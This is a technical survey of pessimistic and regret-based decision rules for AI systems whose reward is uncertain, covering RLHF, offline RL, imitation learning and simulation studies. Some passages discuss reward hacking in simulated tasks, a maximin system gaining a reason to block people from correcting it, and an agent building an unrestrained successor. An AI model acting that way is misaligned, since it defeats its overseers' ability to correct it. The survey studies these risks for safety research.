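Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) prove in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that the baseline rule never chooses a policy worse than the baseline if the set of hypotheses contains the true one. A policy's gain is its value minus the baseline's value, and its score is its lowest gain across the set. The baseline has a gain of 0 under every hypothesis, so the chosen policy, which has the highest score, has a score of at least 0. Its gain under the true hypothesis is at least its score, so it does at least as well as the baseline.

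The same reasoning limits how far the chosen policy can trail any rival. Its true gain is at least its own score, which is at least the rival's score. Therefore:

shortfall against a rival ≤ rival's true gain − rival's smallest gain over the set

The right-hand side measures the uncertainty about that rival. If R1 is true, D's gain over E is 4. Its smallest gain under any of the hypotheses is −1, so E can trail D by at most 5 points, and it actually trails by 4. If all the hypotheses agree about a rival's gain, the bound is zero and the chosen policy does at least as well as that rival.

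Petrik and colleagues treat the reward as known and the environment's responses as uncertain, but they call the extension to estimated rewards straightforward, and the proof above works for either kind of uncertainty. They contrast their rule with a common test that accepts a new policy only if its lowest value exceeds the baseline's highest value. D is better than the coin toss under every hypothesis, but it fails this test because its lowest value is 2 and the coin toss is worth 6 under R1 and R2. The test gives the wrong result because it compares the two policies under different hypotheses.

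Randomizing can help here too. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first scenario and 0 in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 1/2. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in their setting. It becomes tractable when the designer knows exactly how the environment responds to the baseline, because the baseline's value is then a constant and the problem reduces to maximin.

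The rule can guarantee an improvement only when some other policy beats the baseline under every hypothesis, so a good baseline is hard to improve on. If the baseline is A, the system keeps A, because no other policy is worth 10 under R1. Syed and Schapire's apprentice used the same rule with the expert as the baseline, and it improved on experts whose driving was bad under every possible weighting of the features.

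The size of the set also matters less when the rule measures gains over a baseline. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) study learning from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour. An opponent picks a value function under which the learner scores poorly, and a setting β determines how closely that function must fit the recorded rewards. If the opponent minimizes the learner's lead over the recorded behaviour, the learner does at least as well as that behaviour for every β, given unlimited data and a rich enough class of functions. At β = 0, the learner ignores the rewards and essentially imitates the recorded behaviour. If the opponent instead minimizes the learner's absolute value, as in maximin, the learner improves on the recorded behaviour only when β is well chosen. In one of their tests, the relative version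 beat the recorded behaviour for β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only within a narrow range.

### Pessimism when the data are comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply worst-case reasoning to rewards learned from people's choices. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. They fit the weights to n comparisons and keep every set of weights close enough to the best fit. "Close" depends on the data, so the set is narrow along directions that the comparisons tested often and wide along the rest. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy with the highest worst-case value over this set satisfies, apart from a small correction:

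shortfall ≤ constant × √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n] × coverage term

The coverage term is large if the comparisons provide little information about the features of the competing policy. That policy need not be optimal, so the bound holds against every competing policy at once, as does the bound for the baseline rule.

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so Zhu and colleagues also subtract a reference answer's features as a baseline before taking the worst case. Suppose one answer has features (1, 1) and the other has (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so comparing them cannot reveal its weight, and the worst-case value of either answer can be extremely low. Subtracting the second answer's features removes the unknown weight from the calculation, and the coverage term falls to at most 1.

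Optimizing a single best-fit reward can fail where the pessimistic rule succeeds. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which the policy that is best for the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A rarely compared action can win its few comparisons by luck and so get the highest fitted reward, but its worst-case reward stays low.

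This method takes the worst case over an explicit set, which is hard to do with a neural network. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, get a similar guarantee by changing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure coverage by the ratio of each answer's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives:

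C(π) = average under π of [π(answer) / starting probability of answer]

The starting model itself has C = 1. A policy that always gives an answer with a starting probability of 1 percent has C = 100. If the comparisons come from the starting model, C limits how much the learned reward's accuracy on those answers carries over to the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error on the policy's answers ≤ √[C(π) × mean squared error on the starting model's answers]

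If the typical error on the starting model's answers is 0.1 and C is 25, the policy's average reward could be off by 0.5.

The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. For an answer that has become 100 times as likely, that logarithm is about 4.6, whereas a penalty on C uses the ratio itself, 100. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which equals C up to a constant and a factor of two. At a strength of 0.1, scoring a rare answer 1 point too high then makes it only about 9 times as likely, instead of about 22,000 times with the KL penalty alone.

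Their algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the logarithm of the probability ratio as the reward, and the new version adds the ratio itself. For a suitable penalty strength, the new version's shortfall against a chosen policy π is proportional to √[C(π)/n], so matching a policy with C = 100 can take 100 times as many comparisons as matching the starting model. DPO's bound depends on the worst-covered policy available, even if π is well covered. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the same kind of coverage ratio for a method that doesn't require knowing how the answers in the data were generated.

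These guarantees have conditions that a developer can't easily check. The class of policies must contain the one that is optimal under the true reward and the new penalty. The best penalty strength depends on the rival's coverage, which is unknown. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because people pick a good answer over a terrible one so consistently that their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. Huang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible if people's choices don't follow from a reward function, for example because they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

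*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a general version of the argument, in which the learner keeps every value function that fits the data and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them assigns it. The guarantee then holds against any policy the data cover, even if they don't cover the optimal one.

### Between the average and the minimum

Maximin ranks policies by their reward under the hypothesis least favourable to each, however improbable that hypothesis is. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is less extreme because it averages over a chosen share of the worst cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for rewards. For a risk level α, the *value at risk* is the smallest reward z for which the probability of a reward of at most z is at least α. CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes,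 so it equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α goes to 0.

Suppose the system's credences in R1, R2 and R3 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is 0.5. The worst half of A's outcomes consists of a value of 0 with probability 0.2 and a value of 2 with probability 0.3, which average 1.2. The worst half averages 5 for D and 3 for E, so the system picks D. It switches to E only if α is below 0.25. CVaR can also offset overconfidence. With credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected-value rule picks A, but CVaR picks D for any α between 0.125 and about 0.43.

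The risk that CVaR guards against depends on which quantity varies. In the example, the reward hypothesis varies, as it does in BROIL, an imitation learning method. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes a version of RLHF that instead averages over the worst fraction of a model's responses, all scored by the same reward model. This protects users from occasional bad answers, but not from bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

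Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive another rule that lies between the average and the minimum. Imagine an opponent who changes the weights on a committee's members to lower the average score of an answer. The opponent pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original equal ones. The best the opponent can do is to weight each member in proportion to exp(−score/β), and the result is:

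combined score = −β × ln[average of exp(−score/β)]

If β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them fixed, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, all the weight moves to the lowest scorer, and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The formula therefore includes three rules that Coste and colleagues had tested as separate heuristics.

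Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-member committee in which eight members score a suspect answer highly and two flag it. If the eight give it 8 points and the other two give it 2, the mean is 6.8 and the sample variance is 6.4.

| β | Weight on the two low scorers | Combined score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| 3 | 65% | 5.53 | 5.73 |
| 1 | 99% | 3.60 | 3.60 |
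| 0.5 | 100% | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 2.16 | −25.20 |

An answer that all ten members score at 5 loses to the suspect answer on the plain mean, but wins once β is below about 2.2. Below about 0.67, the variance penalty pushes the suspect answer's score under 2, which is lower than any member's score, so no reweighting of the committee could produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small committees, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71 percent for five members.

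Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so disagreement raises the score. With β = 10, the suspect answer would then score 7.05. Pessimism is therefore an extra choice, which they justify by the danger of reward hacking. No value of β corrects a shared error, because the formula leaves a unanimous score unchanged.

Scoring each answer separately also differs from hedging over whole policies. Suppose only R1 and R2 are in the set. A and B each have a lowest value of 2, so a system that takes the minimum for each answer assigns 2 to a coin toss between them, even though the coin toss is worth 6 under either hypothesis. This rule is more pessimistic than maximin over policies because it lets the opponent pick a new hypothesis for every answer, which leaves out the benefit of spreading the risk.

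### Doing nothing as the baseline

The baseline rule also suggests a design for a low-impact AI system. The designer rescales each reward hypothesis so that shutting down immediately has a value of 0, and has the system maximize the lowest value across the hypotheses. The system then acts only if it expects acting to be at least as good as shutting down under every hypothesis. In the running example, if E stands for shutting down, the system does nothing.

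This often happens. If the set contains a reward function and its negation, as in Turner's proof, no action can improve on a shutdown under both. If the set does allow some action, the rule prioritizes the hypothesis under which reward is hardest to improve, because the gain there is smallest. A softer minimum, such as the formula above with a moderate β, would spread effort more evenly across the hypotheses.

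A mistaken hypothesis causes a different problem. If people would later notice the mistake and build a new system without that hypothesis, plain maximin may give the current system a reason to stop them, because the result would score worse under the mistaken hypothesis. Measuring from the shutdown helps, because the correction would also happen if the system were off and so doesn't count as a loss. The system also can't block the correction at the expense of the new system's objective, as long as that objective is in its own set. Otherwise, the rule doesn't protect that objective. This approach also relies on an accurate forecast of what people would do after a shutdown, and an error in that forecast shifts the zero point.

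Learning about the objective conflicts with the guarantee as well. Suppose only R1 and R2 remain, and an observation will point to the right one 75 percent of the time. A policy that takes A or B accordingly has an expected value of 8 under either hypothesis, compared with 7 for D. So a system using maximin can use evidence without prior probabilities if it chooses its policy before the observation. But if the observation is misleading, the system gets 2 points, less than the 3 it would get by shutting down. A designer who wants the guarantee to hold after every observation must give up this policy. Both hypotheses then stay in the set whatever the system observes, so it always picks D.

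### Imprecise beliefs and unknown dangers

Worst-case reasoning can also apply to how the world behaves. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines an *imprecise belief* as a closed convex set of probability distributions, and its expected reward as the lowest expected reward over the set. Suppose a robot can carry a box through a crowd, which succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9 depending on what people do, or go around, which succeeds with probability 0.5. Regret in this framework is the shortfall from the best worst-case expected reward. The worst-case probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, so the benchmark for 1,000 trips is 500 expected successes. A robot that always goes around has no regret, even if going through the crowd would have succeeded 900 times.

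The benchmark is higher if a narrower model is also true. For example, if the learner's list includes a model in which the crowd route succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and people do behave that way, a learner with low regret against every model on the list must average about 0.8. No model has to describe people exactly, as long as its set of distributions contains what they do. This relaxes the condition that failed for R4, where no hypothesis in the set came close to the truth. However, vaguer models give weaker guarantees. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for finite problems grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They also assume a known reward function, so the learner always sees how well it did.

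An agent might also face dangers that nobody has listed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps the most probable ones until they cover a chosen share of its belief, and maximizes its worst-case reward over those. It sometimes defers to a mentor. In the running example, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent would keep R1 and R2 and choose D if the share were 80 percent, but would keep all three hypotheses and choose E if it were 95 percent.

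Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward. It is a version of AIXI, an idealized agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment, with more for those that a shorter program can describe. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent used to rewards near 1 has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it believes with probability p that it will get −L from now on, then:

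predicted value ≤ 1 − (L + 1) × p

With L = 999, the predicted value falls to −1 once p reaches 0.002. When the predicted value is −1 or lower, the agent hands control to a mentor, which can be a human operator or a trusted AI policy.

The safety proof relies on the breadth of the prior, so nobody has to specify which events are bad. For any event that has not happened yet and that a K-bit program can recognize, the agent considers an environment that matches everything so far but gives a reward of −L forever once the event happens. Describing this environment takes only about K extra bits, so its probability is at least about 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. If L is larger than 2^K times another constant, any action that triggers the event has a predicted value of −1 or less. The optimizing part of the agent acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never triggers the event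 before a mentor does.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. To learn what the mentors know, the agent hands control to one of them at random times, with a probability that falls over time. This can take a very long time. Under their schedule, with a discount factor of 0.99, mentors control about 70 percent of the steps around step one million and still about 4 percent around step one trillion.

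The agent is not computable, so any real version would be an approximation. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, including any outcome that requires better performance than the mentors can achieve, provided a short program can recognize that outcome. The mentors must themselves be safe, even in situations that the optimizing part created. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

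### The case against pessimism

A pessimistic system avoids options it has little information about, including excellent ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this effect for methods that subtract a penalty where data are scarce. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a trade-off in which pessimism reduces overestimates but increases underestimates, with a setting that ranges from naive to fully pessimistic.

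More data may not remove the bias that pessimism introduces. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which adds pessimism to DPO, reports synthetic experiments with known rewards. The policy's shortfall fell as the training set grew but levelled off above zero, and the paper attributes the remaining gap to pessimism. A version that guarded against every possible weighting, instead of a smaller set calibrated on data, did worse at every sample size and levelled off at a larger shortfall.

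Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether learning from fixed data needs a penalty for uncertainty. Their simplest example has two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain no plays of the second. An agent with a large enough penalty plays the first machine in all 100 rounds and wins about 50 times. An agent that maximizes expected reward over its beliefs tries the second machine and then settles on whichever seems better. If ten tries are enough to tell, this agent wins about 90 times when the second machine pays out 90 percent of the time, and about 46 times when it pays out 10 percent.

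For a single play, minimax regret is less passive than maximin. If the first machine pays out with probability 0.5 and the second machine's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, maximin always plays the first, while minimax regret favors a coin toss between them because it has a worst-case regret of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for either machine alone.

Ni and colleagues tested their method on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. It had the best average score on seven, three by a statistically significant margin. However, the best method with explicit pessimism scored higher on average in all four groups of tasks. The gap was small for one group of walking and running tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and large for a robot ant in a maze (28.8 against 64.9). Their method was among the best on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor behaviour or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with decent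 behaviour and narrow coverage.

Ni and colleagues got mixed results when they added a penalty to their own method. It raised the score on one hopping task from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties significantly worsened results on six of eight low-quality datasets. Even without the penalty, the method is somewhat cautious, since it stops simulating the future wherever its models disagree too much. When Ni and colleagues made it stop much earlier, its scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets because it overestimated how well its policies would do.

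The slot machine argument works because each play gives a true reward. As with a committee of policies, trials can't resolve uncertainty about the reward function itself unless someone who knows the objective judges the results. By then, an unfamiliar action may have done lasting harm.

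## Experiments in simulated decision problems

In a simulation, experimenters write down the true reward function, hide it from the system, and afterwards compute exactly how far the system fell short of the best policy. They usually also choose the reward hypotheses, and normally include the true reward. These experiments can therefore show how hedging helps and hurts when the true reward is among the hypotheses, but not how well it works when the true reward is one that nobody listed, like R4.

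### Choosing what to ask

Hedging limits the loss while the objective is unknown and can also help a system decide which questions to ask. In a 2009 study, Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The system started with an upper and a lower bound on each reward. It could ask a simulated user whether a reward was at least as high as the midpoint between its bounds, so each answer halved the gap between them.

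Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which question to ask. One always asks about the state and action with the widest reward interval. The other multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy takes that action in that state, and asks about the largest product. Under minimax regret, this second method also considers the actions of the rival policy that beats the current one by the most in the worst case. They combined each method with minimax regret and with maximin, which made four systems.

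With minimax regret and the weighted questions, worst-case regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, but proving this took the remaining questions. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8 percent of their original total width, compared with 15.6 percent when the minimax regret system always asked about the widest interval. The system asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few, enough to narrow an interval to 1/256 of its width.

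The maximin systems had much higher true regret. Except at the very start, they also had lower worst-case values than the minimax regret system with weighted questions, even though maximin optimizes worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the choice of questions. The running example suggests why maximin leads to worse questions. Maximin selects E, which is worth 3 under every hypothesis, so a question about E reveals nothing. Minimax regret selects D and compares it with its strongest rivals, A and B, so its questions concern actions whose values could change the decision.

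The second test was a computing task in which a system divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. It has 90 states and ten actions, which makes 900 state-action pairs. To answer each question, a server has to run a lengthy simulation to determine the value of a given allocation. Minimax regret with weighted questions reduced both worst-case and true regret almost to zero after 200 questions. Its questions covered only 12 percent of the pairs, while maximin with weighted questions covered about 68 percent and still did worse.

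Minimax regret requires more computation than maximin, which needs only two linear programs, and computing it exactly was feasible only for small problems. An approximation took under three seconds per question on the computing task, and its average error in random problems was well under 10 percent. A more serious limitation is that the simulated user never made a mistake. A single wrong answer would discard the half of an interval that contains the true reward, and later questions could not recover it.

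### Hazards that the reward leaves out

Someone who writes a reward function by hand usually has a few situations in mind, and the reward may be wrong elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

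P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

A larger β means more trust in the designer. If two possible true rewards differ only in situations that never came up in training, the written reward provides no evidence for one over the other, so the system keeps both.

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid in which a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. The test maps are also 5 percent lava, which the designer forgot to consider when writing the reward. A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava. The hedging robot draws a sample of reward functions that would explain the written one, and picks the path whose lowest value over the sample is highest. It avoids the lava because some of the sampled rewards penalize lava heavily.

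Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated reward hacking. They gave the robot two sensors that agreed during training, but on the test maps one of them mistook lava for the target. The written reward didn't specify which sensor mattered, so the hedging robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The hedging robot still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

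The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, so the results don't show how much the caution hurt performance on the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They add that the method can't work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the designer wants.

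Planning for the worst sampled reward is an extreme form of caution. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make the degree of caution adjustable. Their method, BROIL, maximizes:

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × average value over the worst cases

The second average is the conditional value at risk from the previous section, taken over reward hypotheses. At λ = 1 the system ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the running example, suppose the credences are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the worst cases are the worst 20 percent. A has an expected value of 8.2 but averages only 1 over its worst cases, while D has an expected value of 6.5 and averages 4.5 over its worst cases. The system picks A if λ is above about 0.67 and D if λ is lower.

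Brown and colleagues first applied this to a factory deciding when to replace machine parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but it has a small chance of causing very expensive damage, and this risk grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from these cost distributions and defined the worst cases as the worst 1 percent. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced anything, while the policy for λ = 0 always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes replaced those of middle-aged ones. Policies for intermediate values of λ gave up a little expected value for a large improvement in the worst cases.

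Brown and colleagues' second problem was a grid of red and white cells with unknown costs. The system saw one demonstration, which reached the exit using only white cells. This suggests that red is worse than white but doesn't show how much worse, so the system can't determine whether a short cut through red is worthwhile when starting elsewhere in the grid. They compared BROIL with a risk-neutral method and with LPAL, a maximin method from the same line of work as Syed and Schapire's game. BROIL had a higher expected value and better worst cases than either. LPAL avoided red but tried to visit each colour exactly as often as the demonstrator had, which made it wander and sometimes delayed its exit.

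That comparison puts maximin at a disadvantage. LPAL is normally given which features are good, but Brown and colleagues ran it without that information, and the earlier proof implies that a learner that hedges over both signs of every feature imitates the expert. LPAL's worst case could also include rewards that contradict the demonstration, while BROIL used only rewards that made the demonstration reasonably likely. BROIL's advantage may therefore come as much from its better set of hypotheses as from its rule. The test also had no single true reward, and Brown and colleagues scored every method on the 2,000 sampled rewards that BROIL had optimized for.

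BROIL solves a linear program, so it needs a finite list of states and a known model of the environment. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. Its method runs the current policy and scores each trial under every reward hypothesis, which requires no extra trials. It then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the hypotheses under which the policy did worst. If the worst cases are the worst 5 percent and λ is 0.8, a hypothesis in that group gets six times as much weight, relative to its probability, as one outside it.

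In one test, a simulated robot had to learn to collect trash and stay out of a grey border region from only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. In another, a robot arm had to reach a target. The arm's demonstrations never entered a certain region, so they gave no information about whether that region was good or bad. Javed and colleagues compared their method with learners that optimize the mean of the same reward hypotheses or a single best-fit reward:

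| Task and measure | Hedged | Mean reward | Best-fit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Steps in the grey region | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 16.8 |
| Arm: steps in the unknown region | 1.7 | 13.5 | 28.4 |

The hedged robot was safer and also did better at the task. In the demonstrations, good behaviour coincided with being in the white area where the trash lay. The best-fit reward therefore gave a small bonus for being there, and the robot that optimized it mostly stayed in the white area to collect the bonus. Many of the other hypotheses penalized being in the white area, so the hedged robot could do well under all of them only by picking up trash. For the arm, the difference in steps at the target between hedging and optimizing the mean reward is small compared with the spread between runs, but hedging did not visibly worsen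 performance.

In the video game Boxing, the hedged player scored 23.9, while the other five methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. Javed and colleagues report the trash and Boxing results for the best value of λ, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way, so these results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Too much caution also made training unstable. In a navigation task, λ = 0 gave a lower expected value and worse worst-case results than λ = 0.2, even though λ = 0 optimizes only for the worst cases.

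### Moral theories without a common scale

These experiments put all the hypotheses on one scale before combining them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) instead introduces algorithms for balancing reward functions whose scales are not comparable, and applies them to versions of moral dilemmas that require a series of decisions.

The trolley problem illustrates a weakness of averaging and a weakness of voting. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Suppose one theory counts deaths, so that diverting gains 4 points, while another forbids causing a death and subtracts k points for diverting. Averaging has the scale problem described earlier. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the system diverts the trolley only if k is below 4, but neither theory determines k. A vote weighted by credence avoids this problem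 because its result doesn't depend on k, but it also ignores how much is at stake under each theory. If the second theory has a credence of 0.55, the system won't divert the trolley even if there are 500 people on the main track.

Simulation can show how such rules behave, but it can't show which has the lower regret, because people don't agree on the true reward in a moral dilemma.

### An adversary over training situations

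*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most direct recent tests of regret in training. The system receives the true reward throughout but faces an unknown mix of situations, so the evidence for hedging over rewards is indirect.

A simulated mouse gets a point for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can produce it. *Goal misgeneralization* is when a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, as this mouse does when it finds its way to an empty corner.

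Minimax regret rules out a policy that always sends the mouse to the same place, because that policy has high regret in every maze where the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal after deployment, however much the mix of mazes changes. The proof is simple when the mouse can see which maze it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every maze, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every maze. This simple argument doesn't apply to reward hypotheses, because a system can't see which of them is true.

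In the experiments, regret-based training used an adversary that tried to choose mazes where the current policy had the most regret, while ordinary training sampled mazes from a fixed mix. In the corner task, policies from ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was outside the corner in about 10 percent of the mazes. With every version of regret-based training, 1 percent was enough for them to learn the right goal. The strongest adversary could also modify mazes and had access to the best possible score in each one. Policies trained with it learned the right goal in all three tasks tested, even when only 0.001 percent of the original mazes distinguished the two goals.

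In practice, the best possible score is unknown, so the adversary has to estimate it, for example from the highest score so far. This estimate was poor in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The mazes that mattered had few chests, so the mouse rarely reached a high score there by luck. The adversary then underestimated the regret in those mazes, and the version that could modify mazes did worse than ordinary training. The same error could affect a system that hedges over rewards, since it needs an estimate of the best value under each hypothesis. If it hasn't found a good policy for one of them, that hypothesis will appear to involve little regret, and the system will neglect it.

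### Where regret beat maximin

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that training to maximize the lowest score can lead to the wrong goal when the best possible score is low in some mazes. If the cheese is out of reach, every policy scores zero. An adversary that looks for low scores can keep choosing that maze, and the mouse learns nothing from it. R3 has the same effect in the running example, where it alone determines maximin's choice.

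Together with Regan and Boutilier's results, this suggests that regret has the advantage when the best attainable value differs a lot between hypotheses or situations. It isn't always the best benchmark, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that worst-case planning in Lavaland depends on where each reward function has its zero point, which serves as the benchmark. They tried three zero points in a preliminary test:

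- the value of the starting position, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure
- the value of its average behaviour in training
- a smoothed version of the best attainable value under each hypothesis, which makes the rule similar to minimax regret

The second, which makes the training behaviour the baseline policy, worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a similar path. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

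Brown and colleagues also ran BROIL with and without a baseline on the grid of red and white cells. At λ = 0, the version with the baseline, which scored a policy by its lead over the demonstrator, avoided red cells completely. The version without it, which used plain values, took a short cut through one red cell. Under some of the hypotheses, white cells were penalized too, and red ones only slightly more, so the longer route was also risky. Each version did better on its own measure of the worst cases, and the experiment had no true reward for judging between them.

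### Repairing a reward by asking about it

A system can also reduce its uncertainty by asking for help where its reward is most likely to be wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps a single written reward and corrects it over several rounds. In each round, the system trains a policy on the current reward and asks whether this policy or a *reference policy* behaves better. The reference policy can be a crude rule or an imitation of past decisions. The system then fits a correction to the answers and adds it to the written reward.

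Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method keeps the correction close to zero for behaviour the written reward already ranks properly. Where the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, it tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour instead of raising the score of the better one. This suits reward hacking, where the usual error is a score that is too high.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested reward repair on four simulated tasks with known faults in the written reward, involving traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and watering tomatoes. In the traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the automated cars learned to block the on-ramp so that nobody could merge and slow the traffic down. The repaired rewards led to policies that outperformed the reference policy in every task. After the first round of questions, no alternative method did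 significantly better than repair in any task, and in every task except traffic, repair significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round.

One cautious alternative asked no questions and optimized the written reward while staying close to the reference policy. It did worse because the reference policies were poor. Another learned an ensemble of rewards from scratch and asked about the behaviours its members disagreed on most. It performed about as well as repair on the traffic task but was unstable on the tomato task. The study used this ensemble to choose questions, not to limit losses, so it doesn't compare repair with hedging.

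All the answers came from a program that knew the true reward and made random errors of a known kind, and the averages cover only three runs. The repaired rewards were also not completely safe to optimize, since the patients' results eventually got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained much longer on the repaired insulin reward.

### The price of caution

In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of suddenly making a system cautious after it has learned from comparisons. UBP2 trains ensembles to predict the reward, the movement of a robot arm and the long-term value of each action. During training, it plans towards outcomes on which the ensemble members disagree, because it learns the most from them. On ten tasks from Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark that Ge and colleagues also used, this raised the average success rate over the course of training from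 62.6 to 76.1 percent.

For four of the tasks, Nabail and colleagues then reversed the sign at test time, so that the system avoided whatever its ensembles disagreed about:

| Task | Success, standard test | Success, cautious test |
|---|---|---|
| Press a coffee button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Open a faucet | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Open a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 36.4% | 6.4% |

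Nabail and colleagues suggest that disagreement in UBP2 mainly marks places worth exploring and is not a reliable sign of danger. Performance was much lower in the cautious test than in the standard one, though the cautious results varied a lot between runs in three of the four tasks. Some of the loss may come from planning rather than caution, because the system follows its learned policy in the standard test but plans with a penalty in the cautious one.

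Caution reduced performance much more here than in the earlier experiments. In BROIL's factory problem, hedging lowered expected value only slightly, and the hedged arm in Javed and colleagues' test spent at least as long at its target as the arm that optimized the mean reward. The hedged arm avoided a region that was bad under some interpretations of the demonstrations, and it could usually reach the target another way. One difference is that UBP2's penalty also covered uncertainty about how the arm would move and about long-term value, and a robot can't open a drawer without making movements it is unsure of. Reward uncertainty seems to have been a minor part of the signal. When Nabail and colleagues removed only that part from the exploration bonus, average success fell from 76.1 to 75.5 percent.

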